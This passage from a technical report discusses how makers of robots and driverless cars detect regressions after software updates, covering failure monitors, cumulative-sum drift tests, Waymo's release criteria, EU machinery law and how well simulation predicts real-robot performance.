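3. FIPER adds up each score over the last few moments and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It sets the thresholds from successful episodes, so nobody has to collect examples of failure.

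Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking them, and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They provoked failures by changing conditions such as block sizes and starting positions. FIPER flagged about 91% of the failed episodes, on average after 30% of the maximum episode length, but it also flagged about 35% of the successful ones. With stricter thresholds, it flagged only 16% of the successes, but it caught 72% of the failures and caught them later.

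That many false alarms is a serious problem for a robot that usually succeeds. Suppose the warehouse robot fails in 5% of episodes and its monitor performs as FIPER did. In 1,000 episodes, the monitor would flag about 46 of the 50 failures and about 332 of the 950 successes, so only one alarm in eight would be right. Stopping the robot at every alarm would interrupt more than a third of its episodes. Counting alarms would also be a poor way to detect drift, because doubling the failure rate to 10% would raise the count only from about 378 to 406.

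The paper proves a limit on false alarms, but only for successful episodes in conditions like those used to set the thresholds, and the proof doesn't apply to the type of threshold behind the 91% result. The researchers also chose the threshold type and the length of the time window based on results from the same five tasks, which probably makes FIPER look somewhat better than it is. Each controller they tested had learned a single task, so the method's performance on a large vision-language-action model is still unknown.

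Like TAIL-Safe, FIPER relies on the controller's own image network, so the maker would have to retrain FIPER and reset its thresholds after every update. A rise in alarms might then come from the changes to the monitor rather than from the new controller's behavior.

MazraehKhatiri's Superialist monitors drones that run the PX4 autopilot, using only their control signals and no access to the inside of the navigation software. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, learns from normal flights. When the drone's commands become erratic, the autoencoder reconstructs them poorly and Superialist raises a warning. The dissertation reports a precision of up to 96%, meaning that 96% of the patterns Superialist flagged in its best test were uncertain flying. It could warn of unsafe states up to 50 seconds in advance.

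MazraehKhatiri found that anomalous navigation preceded up to 89% of unsafe states. This supports the idea that indecision comes before danger, but it doesn't show how often indecision passes harmlessly. Neither does the 96%, which measures how well Superialist detects uncertainty rather than how well it predicts collisions. All three figures are the best that MazraehKhatiri obtained, and they come from drones avoiding obstacles. A 50-second warning would be ample for a drone on a long flight but is hardly possible for a robot arm that finishes its task in 15 seconds.

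A warning that comes too late to prevent a failure can still improve the next release. MazraehKhatiri proposes passing the flagged scenes to Surrealist, the program that generated ANYbotics' tests, to be recreated in simulation and used to produce regression tests.

### Counting failures over weeks

A failure rate that creeps up from 5% to 10% needs a different kind of monitor, because any single day's extra crooked boxes could be bad luck. The cumulative-sum test, a standard tool in factory quality control, keeps a running total of the evidence that failures have become more common. After each episode,

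new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score)

The score depends on the normal failure rate p₀ and the higher rate p₁ that the maker wants to catch:

- after a failure, the score is ln(p₁ ÷ p₀)
- after a success, the score is ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a rise from 5% to 10%, a failure adds ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05), or 0.69, and a success subtracts 0.054. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 3.

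A single failure lifts the total from 0 to 0.69, and 13 successes in a row bring it back to 0. If the robot fails once in 20 episodes, the total usually returns to 0 before the next failure. If it fails once in ten, the total climbs by about 0.2 every ten episodes on average. Five failures within 13 episodes are enough to set off the alarm much sooner.

Standard approximations give the average wait for an alarm, where h is the threshold:

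delay after the rate has doubled ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) ÷ average gain per episode = 2.05 ÷ 0.0207 ≈ 100 episodes

time between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ average loss per episode = 16.1 ÷ 0.0167 ≈ 1,000 episodes

The average gain applies to a robot that fails 10% of the time, and the average loss applies to one that fails 5% of the time. The formulas leave out the small amount by which the total overshoots the threshold, so the true waits are somewhat longer.

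How good these numbers are depends on how many robots contribute to the count. This table assumes 200 episodes per robot per day, spread evenly around the clock:

| | Threshold | Time to detect a doubled failure rate | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 3 | half a day | 5 days |
| 500 robots counted together | 3 | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| One robot | 10.8 | 2.4 days | 41 years |
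| 500 robots counted together | 10.8 | 7 minutes | 1 month |

A threshold of 3 would raise about 100 false alarms a day across the combined fleet, which would make it useless. Raising the threshold to 10.8 makes false alarms about 3,000 times rarer, while the delay in detecting drift grows less than fivefold, to about 475 episodes. A maker with a large fleet can therefore use a high threshold without waiting too long to detect drift.

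The combined count would almost never reveal a single bad robot. If one of the 500 starts failing twice as often, the fleet's failure rate rises only from 5% to 5.01%, so the maker should also run a separate test on each robot. With a threshold of 10.8, the 500 tests together would raise about one false alarm a month, and each would take two or three days to detect that its robot had got worse.

All of this assumes that the failures are recorded. If the robot sets a box down crooked and reports success, the test counts it as a success. Serious injuries are too rare for a test like this to be much use, but the maker can run it on more frequent warning signs, such as episodes in which the safety layer intervened. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault by looking into a rising rate, although nobody had been hit.

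### Telling a worse controller from harder work

When the alarm goes off, the controller may be no worse than before. Suppose the warehouse robot fails with 3% of rigid boxes and 13% of soft parcels. If its customers start shipping more clothes, its overall failure rate can double without any change in how it handles either:

| | Share of soft parcels | Failures with rigid boxes | Failures with soft parcels | All failures |
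|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 3% | 13% | 5% |
| More soft parcels | 70% | 3% | 13% | 10% |
| Worse controller | 20% | 6% | 26% | 10% |

The maker can tell the last two cases apart by looking at each type of box separately. It can also give each type its own normal failure rate in the cumulative-sum test. If the test is set to detect a doubling of that rate, a failure still adds 0.69 for either type, but a success subtracts 0.16 for a soft parcel and only 0.03 for a rigid box. A week of nothing but soft parcels would no longer look like drift.

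Box type won't explain everything, since a customer may also have dimmed the lights or started hurrying the staff. If updated robots and those still running the incumbent both get worse in the same building, the building or the work has probably changed. If only the updated ones get worse, the update is the most likely cause. This comparison is impossible once the whole fleet has the new version, so it makes sense to leave the incumbent on a few robots for some weeks longer, unless the update fixes something dangerous. To separate wear from a fault in the controller, the maker can install the same controller on a freshly serviced robot and give it the same boxes.

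Public incident counts rarely allow such comparisons. In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars because they were again entering closed freeway lanes, despite a June software update meant to fix the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. A later release may have undone part of the June repair, or the repair may never have covered these closures. The cars may also have driven more freeway miles and passed more roadworks. Choosing between these explanations would require the number of closures the cars passed under each software version. Waymo has taken its cars off freeways for now, which protects road workers whichever explanation is right.

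## The view that release is a judgement on all the evidence, and what the law asks

Suppose the warehouse robot's candidate controller passes the regression suite, matches the incumbent in a statistical comparison, triggers the safety layer no more often than the incumbent, and runs on five robots for two weeks without trouble. At the release meeting, an engineer points out that none of the test scenarios includes a child, and that one customer now lets school groups tour its building. Despite these results, someone responsible for safety could still refuse to release the candidate, or keep it out of that building.

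People who see release as a judgement expect such gaps. Test results can also conflict. If the candidate falls half as often as the incumbent but lands harder, no accepted formula shows which robot is safer. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo approves new versions of its driverless-taxi software. They argue that nobody can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one figure, so reviewers have to weigh the results of many methods together. Those results should include averages, such as injury rates, and single events, such as whether the car obeyed a traffic rule.

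Unlike a script that compares scores with thresholds, a person who has to sign for a release has a reason to look for what the tests left out.

### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The robot's maker might begin with the claim that the robot is safe enough to move boxes in aisles it shares with trained staff, and then break this into smaller claims:

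| Claim | Evidence | Why it might still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it reaches a person | Reaction times and braking distances with the heaviest load | The maker measured braking only on dry floors |
| The robot doesn't fall on people | Falls per hour on the test fleet | The test robots rarely had to step around anyone |
| The maker would notice if either claim stopped being true | Daily counts of falls and interventions | A robot that loses power doesn't record its fall |

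Children on a school tour aren't trained staff, so this argument never covered them, and a reviewer could see that from the opening claim.

Safety specialists call the entries in the last column defeaters. They matter because people who want to release a robot can write a persuasive argument for releasing it. Waymo assigns the safety case to a team that neither develops nor runs the evaluation methods, partly to find defeaters and reduce confirmation bias. Another internal reviewer then checks the safety case for bias.

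Waymo's safety case is mainly about its approval process. It explains why the company's methods should identify an unsafe release, and reviewers then apply those methods to each candidate release.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company reviews a candidate against twelve criteria before major steps such as safety-relevant software updates, new cities and new vehicles.

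Three criteria concern the design of the system. For system safety, engineers look for hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each is, and reduce any risk that exceeds a target. For cybersecurity, they assess how easily an attacker could get in and how much harm would follow. For verification and validation, they write requirements and check each with an explicit, measurable test.

Another three concern problems that Waymo already knows about or finds in service. Engineers rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. If a risk is still above "very low" after they try to reduce it, someone has to review and approve it individually, and the engineers get a deadline for resolving it. Waymo also monitors the cars in service through a field safety programme and can suspend some or all of them as a result.

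The other six criteria concern driving. One covers needless stops, slow driving and stranded cars, so a car can't pass the review by hardly moving, as the shielded robot arm might have done. Another combines all results involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. The remaining four cover collision avoidance, collision rates, traffic rules and severe crashes, and work at least partly as regression checks.

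In the collision-avoidance scenarios, another road user creates a conflict, for example by pulling out in front of the car. Reviewers compare the software's predicted response with that of NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), the reference model Waymo uses to represent an attentive human driver. In each scenario, the software gets a positive mark if it does better than the model, a neutral mark if it does equally well and a negative mark if it does worse. The marks reflect both whether a collision happens and how badly it would injure someone. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score.

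Like any average, a group score can hide a regression. If all scenarios count equally, a candidate will score higher than the incumbent when it beats the model in ten more scenarios but does worse than the model in five more. A robot maker that adopted this method should therefore also list the scenarios in which the candidate did worse than the incumbent. It would usually have to use the incumbent as its reference, since nobody has built a model like NIEON for carrying boxes.

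The collision-rate criterion includes a comparison with earlier releases. Waymo predicts the number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity, using both actual collisions and simulations of what could have happened, such as a near miss that ends differently. Reviewers compare these rates with those of human drivers, adjusted for a fair comparison. They also check whether the rates have got worse since earlier releases, and link changes to particular engineering work. Both comparisons are necessary because a candidate could have twice the incumbent's collision rate and still be safer than a human driver.

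Engineers turn each traffic rule into requirements they can test. The software needs a minimum score in each group of scenarios chosen in advance. For the most important rules, reviewers also compare the software's predicted record, such as the share of encounters in which it obeys the rule, with a target, and examine a sample of events individually. These checks don't catch everything. The 2025 release that drove past stopped school buses presumably went through them.

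The last of the four covers situations that could seriously injure someone. Reviewers ask whether the tests include the foreseeable situations, how the software performs in them, and how often engineers still discover new ones. The discovery rate would be useful to a robot maker too, because if testers find a new dangerous situation every week, many more probably remain undiscovered, however well the candidate performs in the known ones.

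Reviewers also receive what Waymo calls a hillclimbing report, which compares each release with earlier ones on measures that engineers can check often. The report shows whether a change improved what it was supposed to improve. It informs the decision but isn't one of the twelve formal criteria.

### Who can refuse a release

Three groups inside Waymo share the decision:

1. Each method has an owner, a technical expert who recommends targets and writes a report on the candidate.
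2. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation.
3. A Safety Board approves or rejects the release.

The Safety Board also approves the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each round of evaluation. The board can attach conditions to an approval, such as excluding dense fog, limiting the fleet's total mileage, dividing that mileage between cities, or setting the pace of a gradual rollout.

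Missing a target doesn't automatically block a release. Favarò and colleagues write that a single event can stop a deployment, and has done so, but that no criterion formally takes priority over the others. Reviewers can therefore reject a candidate that met every target or approve one that missed a target. Only the power to reject makes up for gaps in the tests. A robot maker could give its reviewers that power but forbid them to approve any candidate that hits a simulated person the incumbent avoided.

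Outsiders can't check such a judgement. The paper contains no numerical targets and gives one threshold as "X%". A reader can't tell whether Waymo's minimum scores are strict, how many of them a typical release misses, or how often the board has refused a release. Everyone who writes, reviews or approves the evidence works for Waymo, the company that wants to release the software.

Waymo replies that industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, and before that on which measures to use. Favarò and colleagues also point to other Waymo publications that explain how it sets some of its targets. The lack of agreed benchmarks is a good reason not to present Waymo's figures as a standard for everyone, but it doesn't explain why the company can't publish them as its own. If Waymo published them, outsiders could at least see whether it had relaxed its targets from one release to the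 next. An outside auditor with access to the confidential reports could check this without publication.

### What EU law requires when the software changes

From 20 January 2027, robot makers in Europe will have to comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but kept that date, which a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment repeats. The regulation covers industrial robot arms and legged robots but not ordinary road vehicles, and drones fall largely under aviation law instead.

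One of its categories, "substantial modification", sounds as if it would cover retraining. But a change to a machine already on the market belongs to this category only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine now needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

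On a plain reading of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), a maker that always planned to retrain its robots doesn't make a substantial modification by doing so, even if a new version is more dangerous. But it can't ignore the risk by calling every update planned, because according to the recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose), the original risk assessment should address the software updates the maker foresees at the time of sale.

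A customer that retrains the robot may take on the manufacturer's legal duties. Suppose a warehouse company trains it to carry long pipes, which the manufacturer never intended, and now needs a light curtain wired into the robot's safety controls to keep people clear of the pipes. This is probably a substantial modification, so the company would take on those duties and have to assess the robot again before putting it back to work. If the robot is part of a larger installation, the company doesn't have to repeat tests on machines that the change doesn't affect.

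The maker's general duties apply to planned updates. It must take account of design changes so that the robots it produces continue to meet the safety requirements. If it has reason to believe that robots already sold don't meet these requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them. It must test samples when it considers this appropriate given the risks. In practice, the maker decides whether an update matters and which tests to repeat. A failed test matters legally only if it shows that the robot no longer meets a safety requirement. For example, a braking distance that has become too long would count, but crooked boxes wouldn't.

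The regulation is stricter about records. A robot must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and must record changes to that software. Its control system must also log each version of the safety software installed after sale, and keep that record for five years after the upload. These records would help an investigator find out which version was running when a robot hurt someone, though they don't prevent regressions.

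### When a learned model protects people

The maker can assess most robots itself. The main exception for learned software is a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. The law requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess such a system. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) advise that when the system is built into a machine, the notified body should assess only that system. The notified body might therefore examine the network that detects people but not the one that places boxes.

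It's unclear whether a model that learns only at the factory is "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the EU regulation gives no technical definition of the term, and thinks it covers much more than many technologists would expect. The recitals exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving", which could describe a network whose parameters never change in service. But they also justify outside assessment on the grounds that these systems are opaque and depend on data, which is also true of a network with fixed parameters. Official guidance hasn't settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that by 11 November 2026 the European Commission had published four chapters of its guide, none of them on substantial modification, and that the editors had not yet agreed on the draft about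 AI safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding in any case.

Legged robots make the question harder, because they may need a learned controller to stop without falling. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A learned balance controller could fit that definition, and the maker might then need an outside assessment of software it wants to retrain every month.

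If the maker chooses type-examination, the notified body checks the design and a sample and issues a certificate for up to five years. The maker must then tell the notified body about any modification that may affect compliance and get additional approval for it. The notified body repeats tests where it considers them necessary. If it concludes that the certificate is no longer valid, it must withdraw it, and the maker must stop placing that type of machine on the market. This procedure is the closest thing in the regulation to a release gate. A maker that updates often may prefer another permitted route, in which the notified body approves and monitors its quality system. It could also keep the learned safety function fixed and retrain only the rest.

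Further rules are due by August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the July 2026 amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems so that makers wouldn't face two separate assessments. In exchange, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The amended articles, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, require these additions to reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, among others. The AI Act also requires makers to test high-risk systems before sale against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance. If the Commission carries this testing requirement over clearly, some robot makers will need written pass marks for their learned safety functions, though they will probably still choose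 the marks themselves.

### Standards, road vehicles and American practice

ISO 10218:2025, the main standard for industrial robots, requires makers to validate safety functions such as speed limits and protective stops. If an update changes one of these functions, the old validation no longer applies to it. But the standard does not cover whether a retrained controller still does its old tasks well, apart from safety. Compliance is also voluntary under EU law. If the EU formally lists a standard, a machine that meets it is legally presumed to satisfy the requirements the standard covers, but a maker may show this in another way.

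Developers of humanoid robots have fewer finished standards to rely on. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, but a draft can't require anyone to retest an update or stop a release.

UN Regulation No. 156 deals specifically with software updates to road vehicles and applies in countries that have adopted it. A carmaker needs an official certificate for its system of managing updates. For each update, it must assess whether the change affects any part of the car that has official approval, and record that the update has passed verification and validation. If the change affects an approval, the authority that granted it decides whether more tests are necessary. Cars must also be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if an installation fails, but this requirement does not cover an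 update that installs correctly and makes the car drive worse.

The United States has not adopted the UN rule. Carmakers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve driverless software or its updates in advance. If a released version has a safety defect, the manufacturer must carry out a recall. States can add conditions. California requires permits for driverless cars, and in 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

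| Rule | Tests after an update | Who judges whether the change matters | Effect of a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, the maker's planned update | The maker chooses | The maker | It must correct any breach of the safety requirements |
| EU, a customer's substantial modification | New assessment of the robot | The customer | The robot can't return to work until it complies |
| EU, a learned safety function with a type certificate | Those the notified body considers necessary | The maker first, then the notified body | The notified body can refuse approval or withdraw the certificate |
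| ISO 10218:2025 | Validation of changed safety functions | The maker or installer | The robot doesn't meet the standard, which is voluntary in the EU |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Verification and validation, with tests the carmaker chooses | The carmaker, and the authority if an approval is affected | The carmaker can't record the update as having passed |
| US federal law | None specified for updates | The carmaker | No automatic block, but a safety defect leads to a recall |

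The Machinery Regulation, UN Regulation No. 156 and US federal law do not require a regression suite by name. They also do not require a maker to count negative flips or to show that a candidate is as good as the incumbent, so an update can make a robot worse and still be legal if the robot stays above the minimum. But a European robot maker has to take responsibility for its updated machines, and it would have little evidence that they still comply if it did not rerun its old tests.

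## Does passing in simulation predict behaviour on the robot?

At two minutes per episode, including the time to put the boxes back, a real robot would need about a week of nonstop running to complete a regression suite of 1,000 scenarios with five runs each. Snyder and colleagues note that comparisons of robot arms often rely on 10 to 60 trials. Makers therefore run most of their tests in simulation.

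Critics doubt that passing in simulation is good evidence of how a controller will behave on the real robot. A simulator may give floors too much grip and cameras too little noise, and it may leave out defects such as a damp corner on a box. Engineers call the resulting difference in behaviour the reality gap. Snyder and colleagues think this gap makes simulation an "imperfect proxy" for real tests. *PolaRiS* (2025) calls existing simulated benchmarks an unreliable signal for improving controllers and offers an alternative that rebuilds real scenes from short video scans.

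### The right score or the right order

A simulator can be wrong about how often a robot succeeds and still be right about which version is better. If a gate asks only whether the candidate is worse than the incumbent, it needs the right order, not the right rates. Here are two invented cases:

| | Incumbent, real | Candidate, real | Incumbent, simulated | Candidate, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
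| Simulated boxes are too slippery | 90% | 82% | 64% | 53% |
| Simulated boxes are solid | 90% | 78% | 94% | 94% |

In simulation, both versions drop too many of the slippery boxes, and every success rate is at least 26 points too low. The simulation still correctly shows that the candidate is worse.

In the other case, the candidate turns faster than the incumbent. Many real boxes hold loose bottles, which slide during the faster turns and tip the box out of the gripper. The simulated boxes are solid, so the regression wouldn't appear in simulation even with more episodes.

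*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robots in a learned simulator, measures errors in the rates separately from errors in the order of the versions. It measures the first with the mean bias error, the average of simulated rate minus real rate. This is −27.5 points for the slippery boxes and +10 for the solid ones, so the simulator with the smaller bias misses the regression. It measures errors in the order with the mean maximum rank violation, which takes the largest real gap between each version and any version that the simulation ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages those gaps. With two versions, this equals the real gap if the simulation reverses their order, and zero if the order is right.

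For some gates, it is not enough that the simulator ranks the versions correctly. A fixed minimum of 92% would reject both versions in the slippery simulator. A five-point tolerance would also be stricter in that simulator than on the real robot, because an eight-point drop on the robot appears as an 11-point drop in the simulator.

### From 97.65% to zero

Kim's fine-tuned model scored 97.65% on a popular benchmark but zero in ROBOGATE. Both tests were simulations, so the result doesn't show how either score compares with performance on a real robot. Kim plans 500 real trials to find out whether ROBOGATE's findings hold on a physical robot.

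Kim blames differences in rendering, contact physics and scenes, and rules out a fault in the test software because a hand-written controller passed all 68 scenarios. But that controller presumably gets each object's position from the simulator, so its runs wouldn't test the camera images that a learned model depends on, or the conversion of the model's outputs into movements.

Both show signs of a mismatch. The model learned from a front camera and a wrist camera, but Kim describes only one camera in ROBOGATE, a screen capture. Kim also applied one scale to the models' commands, multiplying changes in position by 2 centimetres. A model trained with a different scale would keep stopping short or overshooting. Kim suspects this happened with another model, which collided in 66 of the 68 scenarios. The fine-tuned model missed the object every time, even with standard objects in standard light,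 which looks more like one persistent fault than 68 separate difficulties. Kim also claims to have kept the camera and starting conditions the same in the two simulators, but later lists camera placement and table layout among the differences.

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, tested similar models on the same NVIDIA simulation platform, with the robot and cameras set up to match the real recordings used in training. Over 120 tasks with ten episodes each, π0.5 succeeded 28% of the time and GR00T N1.6, the model that Kim fine-tuned, 7.2%. These rates are low, and the models were trained differently from Kim's, but they show that learned models don't always score zero on this platform. On two easy tasks, π0.5 succeeded in at least 90% of episodes under altered lighting. It succeeded in 85% when the researchers moved the external camera and 60% when they moved the wrist camera,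 so removing the wrist camera could plausibly make a model that had learned to use it fail.

Kim's result is good evidence that a high score in one set-up may not carry over to another, but weak evidence about the size of the reality gap. It also gives the warehouse robot's maker a reason to test the incumbent in simulation. If the incumbent works well in real warehouses but scores zero in simulation, something is wrong with the simulation, and the suite can't reveal a regression because no candidate can score below zero.

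### How often simulated and real rankings agree

Several recent studies run the same controllers in simulation and on real robots, then report the correlation between the simulated and real scores. A Pearson correlation of 1 means the paired scores lie on a rising straight line, while a Spearman correlation of 1 means both sets of scores rank the controllers in the same order.

Developers of simulators often report close agreement between simulated and real results. Yang and colleagues compared their simulated results for four models with RoboArena, a ranking based on real-world tests, and found the same order, though the Pearson correlation was only 0.68. With four models, a random order would match one time in 24. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared its results for eight models with the same ranking and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970. *WorldComposer*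 (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four controllers on three tasks. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked only one task with three models. Two succeeded in both simulation and the real world, and the third failed in both. The paper explains that it is very difficult to recreate simulated scenes accurately in the real world.

A study that compared three existing simulators, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), found less agreement. It tested five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes, while changing one aspect of the task at a time. The table gives the Spearman correlations:

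| Simulator | Lighting and blur | Object layout | Wording of the instruction | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the models in the same order as real-world tests when the wording changed, but its ranking didn't correlate with the real one when the lighting changed. A maker therefore can't validate a simulator on one kind of test and trust it for all the others.

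Chance probably explains some of the disagreement. Each model had five real episodes per task for each kind of change, or 45 in all. At a success rate of 50%, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the order of two similar models measured on the real robot could easily be wrong too.

The study also compared which changes lowered performance the most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects had the largest effect, followed by rearranged objects. REALM showed the same pattern, but in VLA-Arena rearranged objects had the largest effect by a wide margin. A maker relying on VLA-Arena might focus on layouts and miss that a candidate had become worse with unfamiliar objects.

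Fine-tuning the models on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the models' pattern of weaknesses matched reality less well than with none. Such fine-tuning could help somebody choose between models, but it would be awkward in a release gate because the maker would be testing a retrained copy instead of the controller it planned to ship, and the retraining could add or remove regressions.

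### What a high correlation leaves open

Most of these studies compare very different models. In RoboLab, the success rates of the four ranked models ranged from 3.4% to 28%. A simulator that can distinguish those models may still miss a five-percentage-point drop between two versions of one controller.

Suppose a maker picks, for each task, the controller that scored best in simulation. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculates how far those picks could fall short of the best ones, given the correlation between simulated and real results. None of the 51 correlations Viola examined, taken from eleven robot papers, guarantees an average shortfall of five percentage points or less. Even the highest, 0.995, allows a shortfall of 14.4 points.

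These are worst cases, and actual losses can be much smaller. In one comparison of SIMPLER with real trials, the correlation of 0.941 could have meant a loss of up to 33.5 points, but the actual loss was 1.7. That good result did not carry over to a comparison with real trials from a different project, where the correlation was only 0.45 and the actual loss was 41.5 points. Using the best overall controller for every task would have lost 25.5 points.

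A correlation between simulated and real results can also be high just because the same tasks are hard in simulation and on the robot. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task in its correlations, but it also reports the mean maximum rank violation, which compares methods only within each task.

Getting the order right within each task isn't enough either, as Viola proves. In this example, the simulation correctly identifies the better version for both kinds of package:

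| | Incumbent, real | Candidate, real | Incumbent, simulated | Candidate, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid boxes | 90% | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| Soft parcels | 50% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 65% | 62.5% | 75% |

The candidate is five points worse on average on the robot but 12.5 points better in simulation, because the simulation exaggerates its gain on parcels. A gate based on the simulated average would release it. A gate that checks each task in simulation would at least show the decline with rigid boxes, but as five points instead of 20.

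### NVIDIA's evaluation method

NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, which explains the method behind RoboLab, warns that a model trained and tested in the same simulated environment may simply have memorised it. RoboLab instead tests models trained on real recordings. Users can add tasks within minutes, so developers can't keep tuning to the same list. NVIDIA also recommends reporting uncertainty. For example, a 90% success rate over 70 episodes has a 95% confidence interval of 80.5% to 95.9%.

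Testers vary many conditions at once, such as camera and object positions, to find out why a model fails. They then train a network to estimate which conditions are most common among the successful episodes. For every model tested, success depended on keeping the wrist camera close to its usual position. A maker could run this analysis on both the incumbent and the candidate. If the candidate tolerated a much smaller camera shift, that would be a regression that a suite with a perfectly placed camera would miss.

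RoboLab mainly covers rigid objects on tables, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture cloth, cables or bags. This would be a serious limitation for the warehouse robot, whose update is meant to improve its handling of soft plastic parcels.

### Simulators learned from video

A world model is a network that has learned to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each movement. It needs no hand-built objects or physical formulas, which makes it attractive for things like soft parcels. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, describe one that Google DeepMind made by fine-tuning its video generator, Veo, on robot recordings. A test works like this:

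1. The controller receives an instruction and images from the robot's four cameras.
2. It chooses its next movements.
3. Veo generates the video that the four cameras would record.
4. The controller responds to the new images, and the cycle continues for eight seconds.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

One study compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics controller in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The full study, which also covered altered scenes, included more than 1,600 real trials. Veo, the video model used for simulation, ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real trials showed. This comparison is closer to regression testing than most of the other studies because the versions belonged to one family.

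They also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects or change the background, then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest version, Veo correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would affect performance least and an unfamiliar object to pick up would affect it most. Versions were harder to compare on unfamiliar objects because every version did badly.

Developers can also use world models to test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. When the researchers told the simulated robot to grab a red block quickly, its gripper touched a person's hand. They then saw the same behaviour in a real test with props. A maker could add scenes like this to its regression suite, though a generated video without contact would be weak evidence that the robot is safe.

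Veo still has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. A world model trained mostly on successful grasps might show a box held firmly when a real one would slip. Veo's scores were lower than the real robot's, but *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which used 20 starting positions for each of four tasks, found simulated scores slightly higher than real ones. It concludes that a policy that does substantially better in its simulator will probably do better in reality, but this doesn't establish whether the simulator can detect small regressions.

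### Where ANYbotics trusts simulation

The ANYbotics engineers MazraehKhatiri surveyed considered the reality gap manageable for navigation. If a robot picks a bad route around two boxes, the mistake usually doesn't depend on the exact texture of the cardboard. Since the engineers' doubts were mainly about perception, MazraehKhatiri recommends using simulation to look for faults in the navigation logic and saving physical tests for conditions that may worsen perception.

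One engineer said people had come to trust the simulated tests because they showed problems the team later saw in the real world. Another had never seen a real-world failure that hadn't already occurred in simulation. But the two new kinds of failure from the field tests first appeared on real robots, and outsiders can't tell how well the team later reproduced them in simulation.

A simulated failure is also easier to follow up than a simulated pass. If the candidate controller backs the robot into a simulated worker, the maker can recreate that scene with a dummy and see whether the real robot does the same. A pass doesn't show which scenes to recreate to find failures the simulation missed.

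### Testing known regressions

A ranking study doesn't tell the maker how many regressions its own gate would miss. To find out, the maker could collect pairs of versions in which real tests have shown the newer one to be worse, run both versions in simulation, and count how many of the known regressions its gate catches. It should also include pairs with no real difference, because a gate that blocks every update would catch every regression. Suppose the results looked like this:

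| Cause of the regression | Known regressions | Caught in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 20 | 18 |
| Grip and contact | 10 | 7 |
| Perception | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 30 |

The overall share is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 87%. The separate rows would be more useful, since they would show that the maker should use more of its real trials to test perception.

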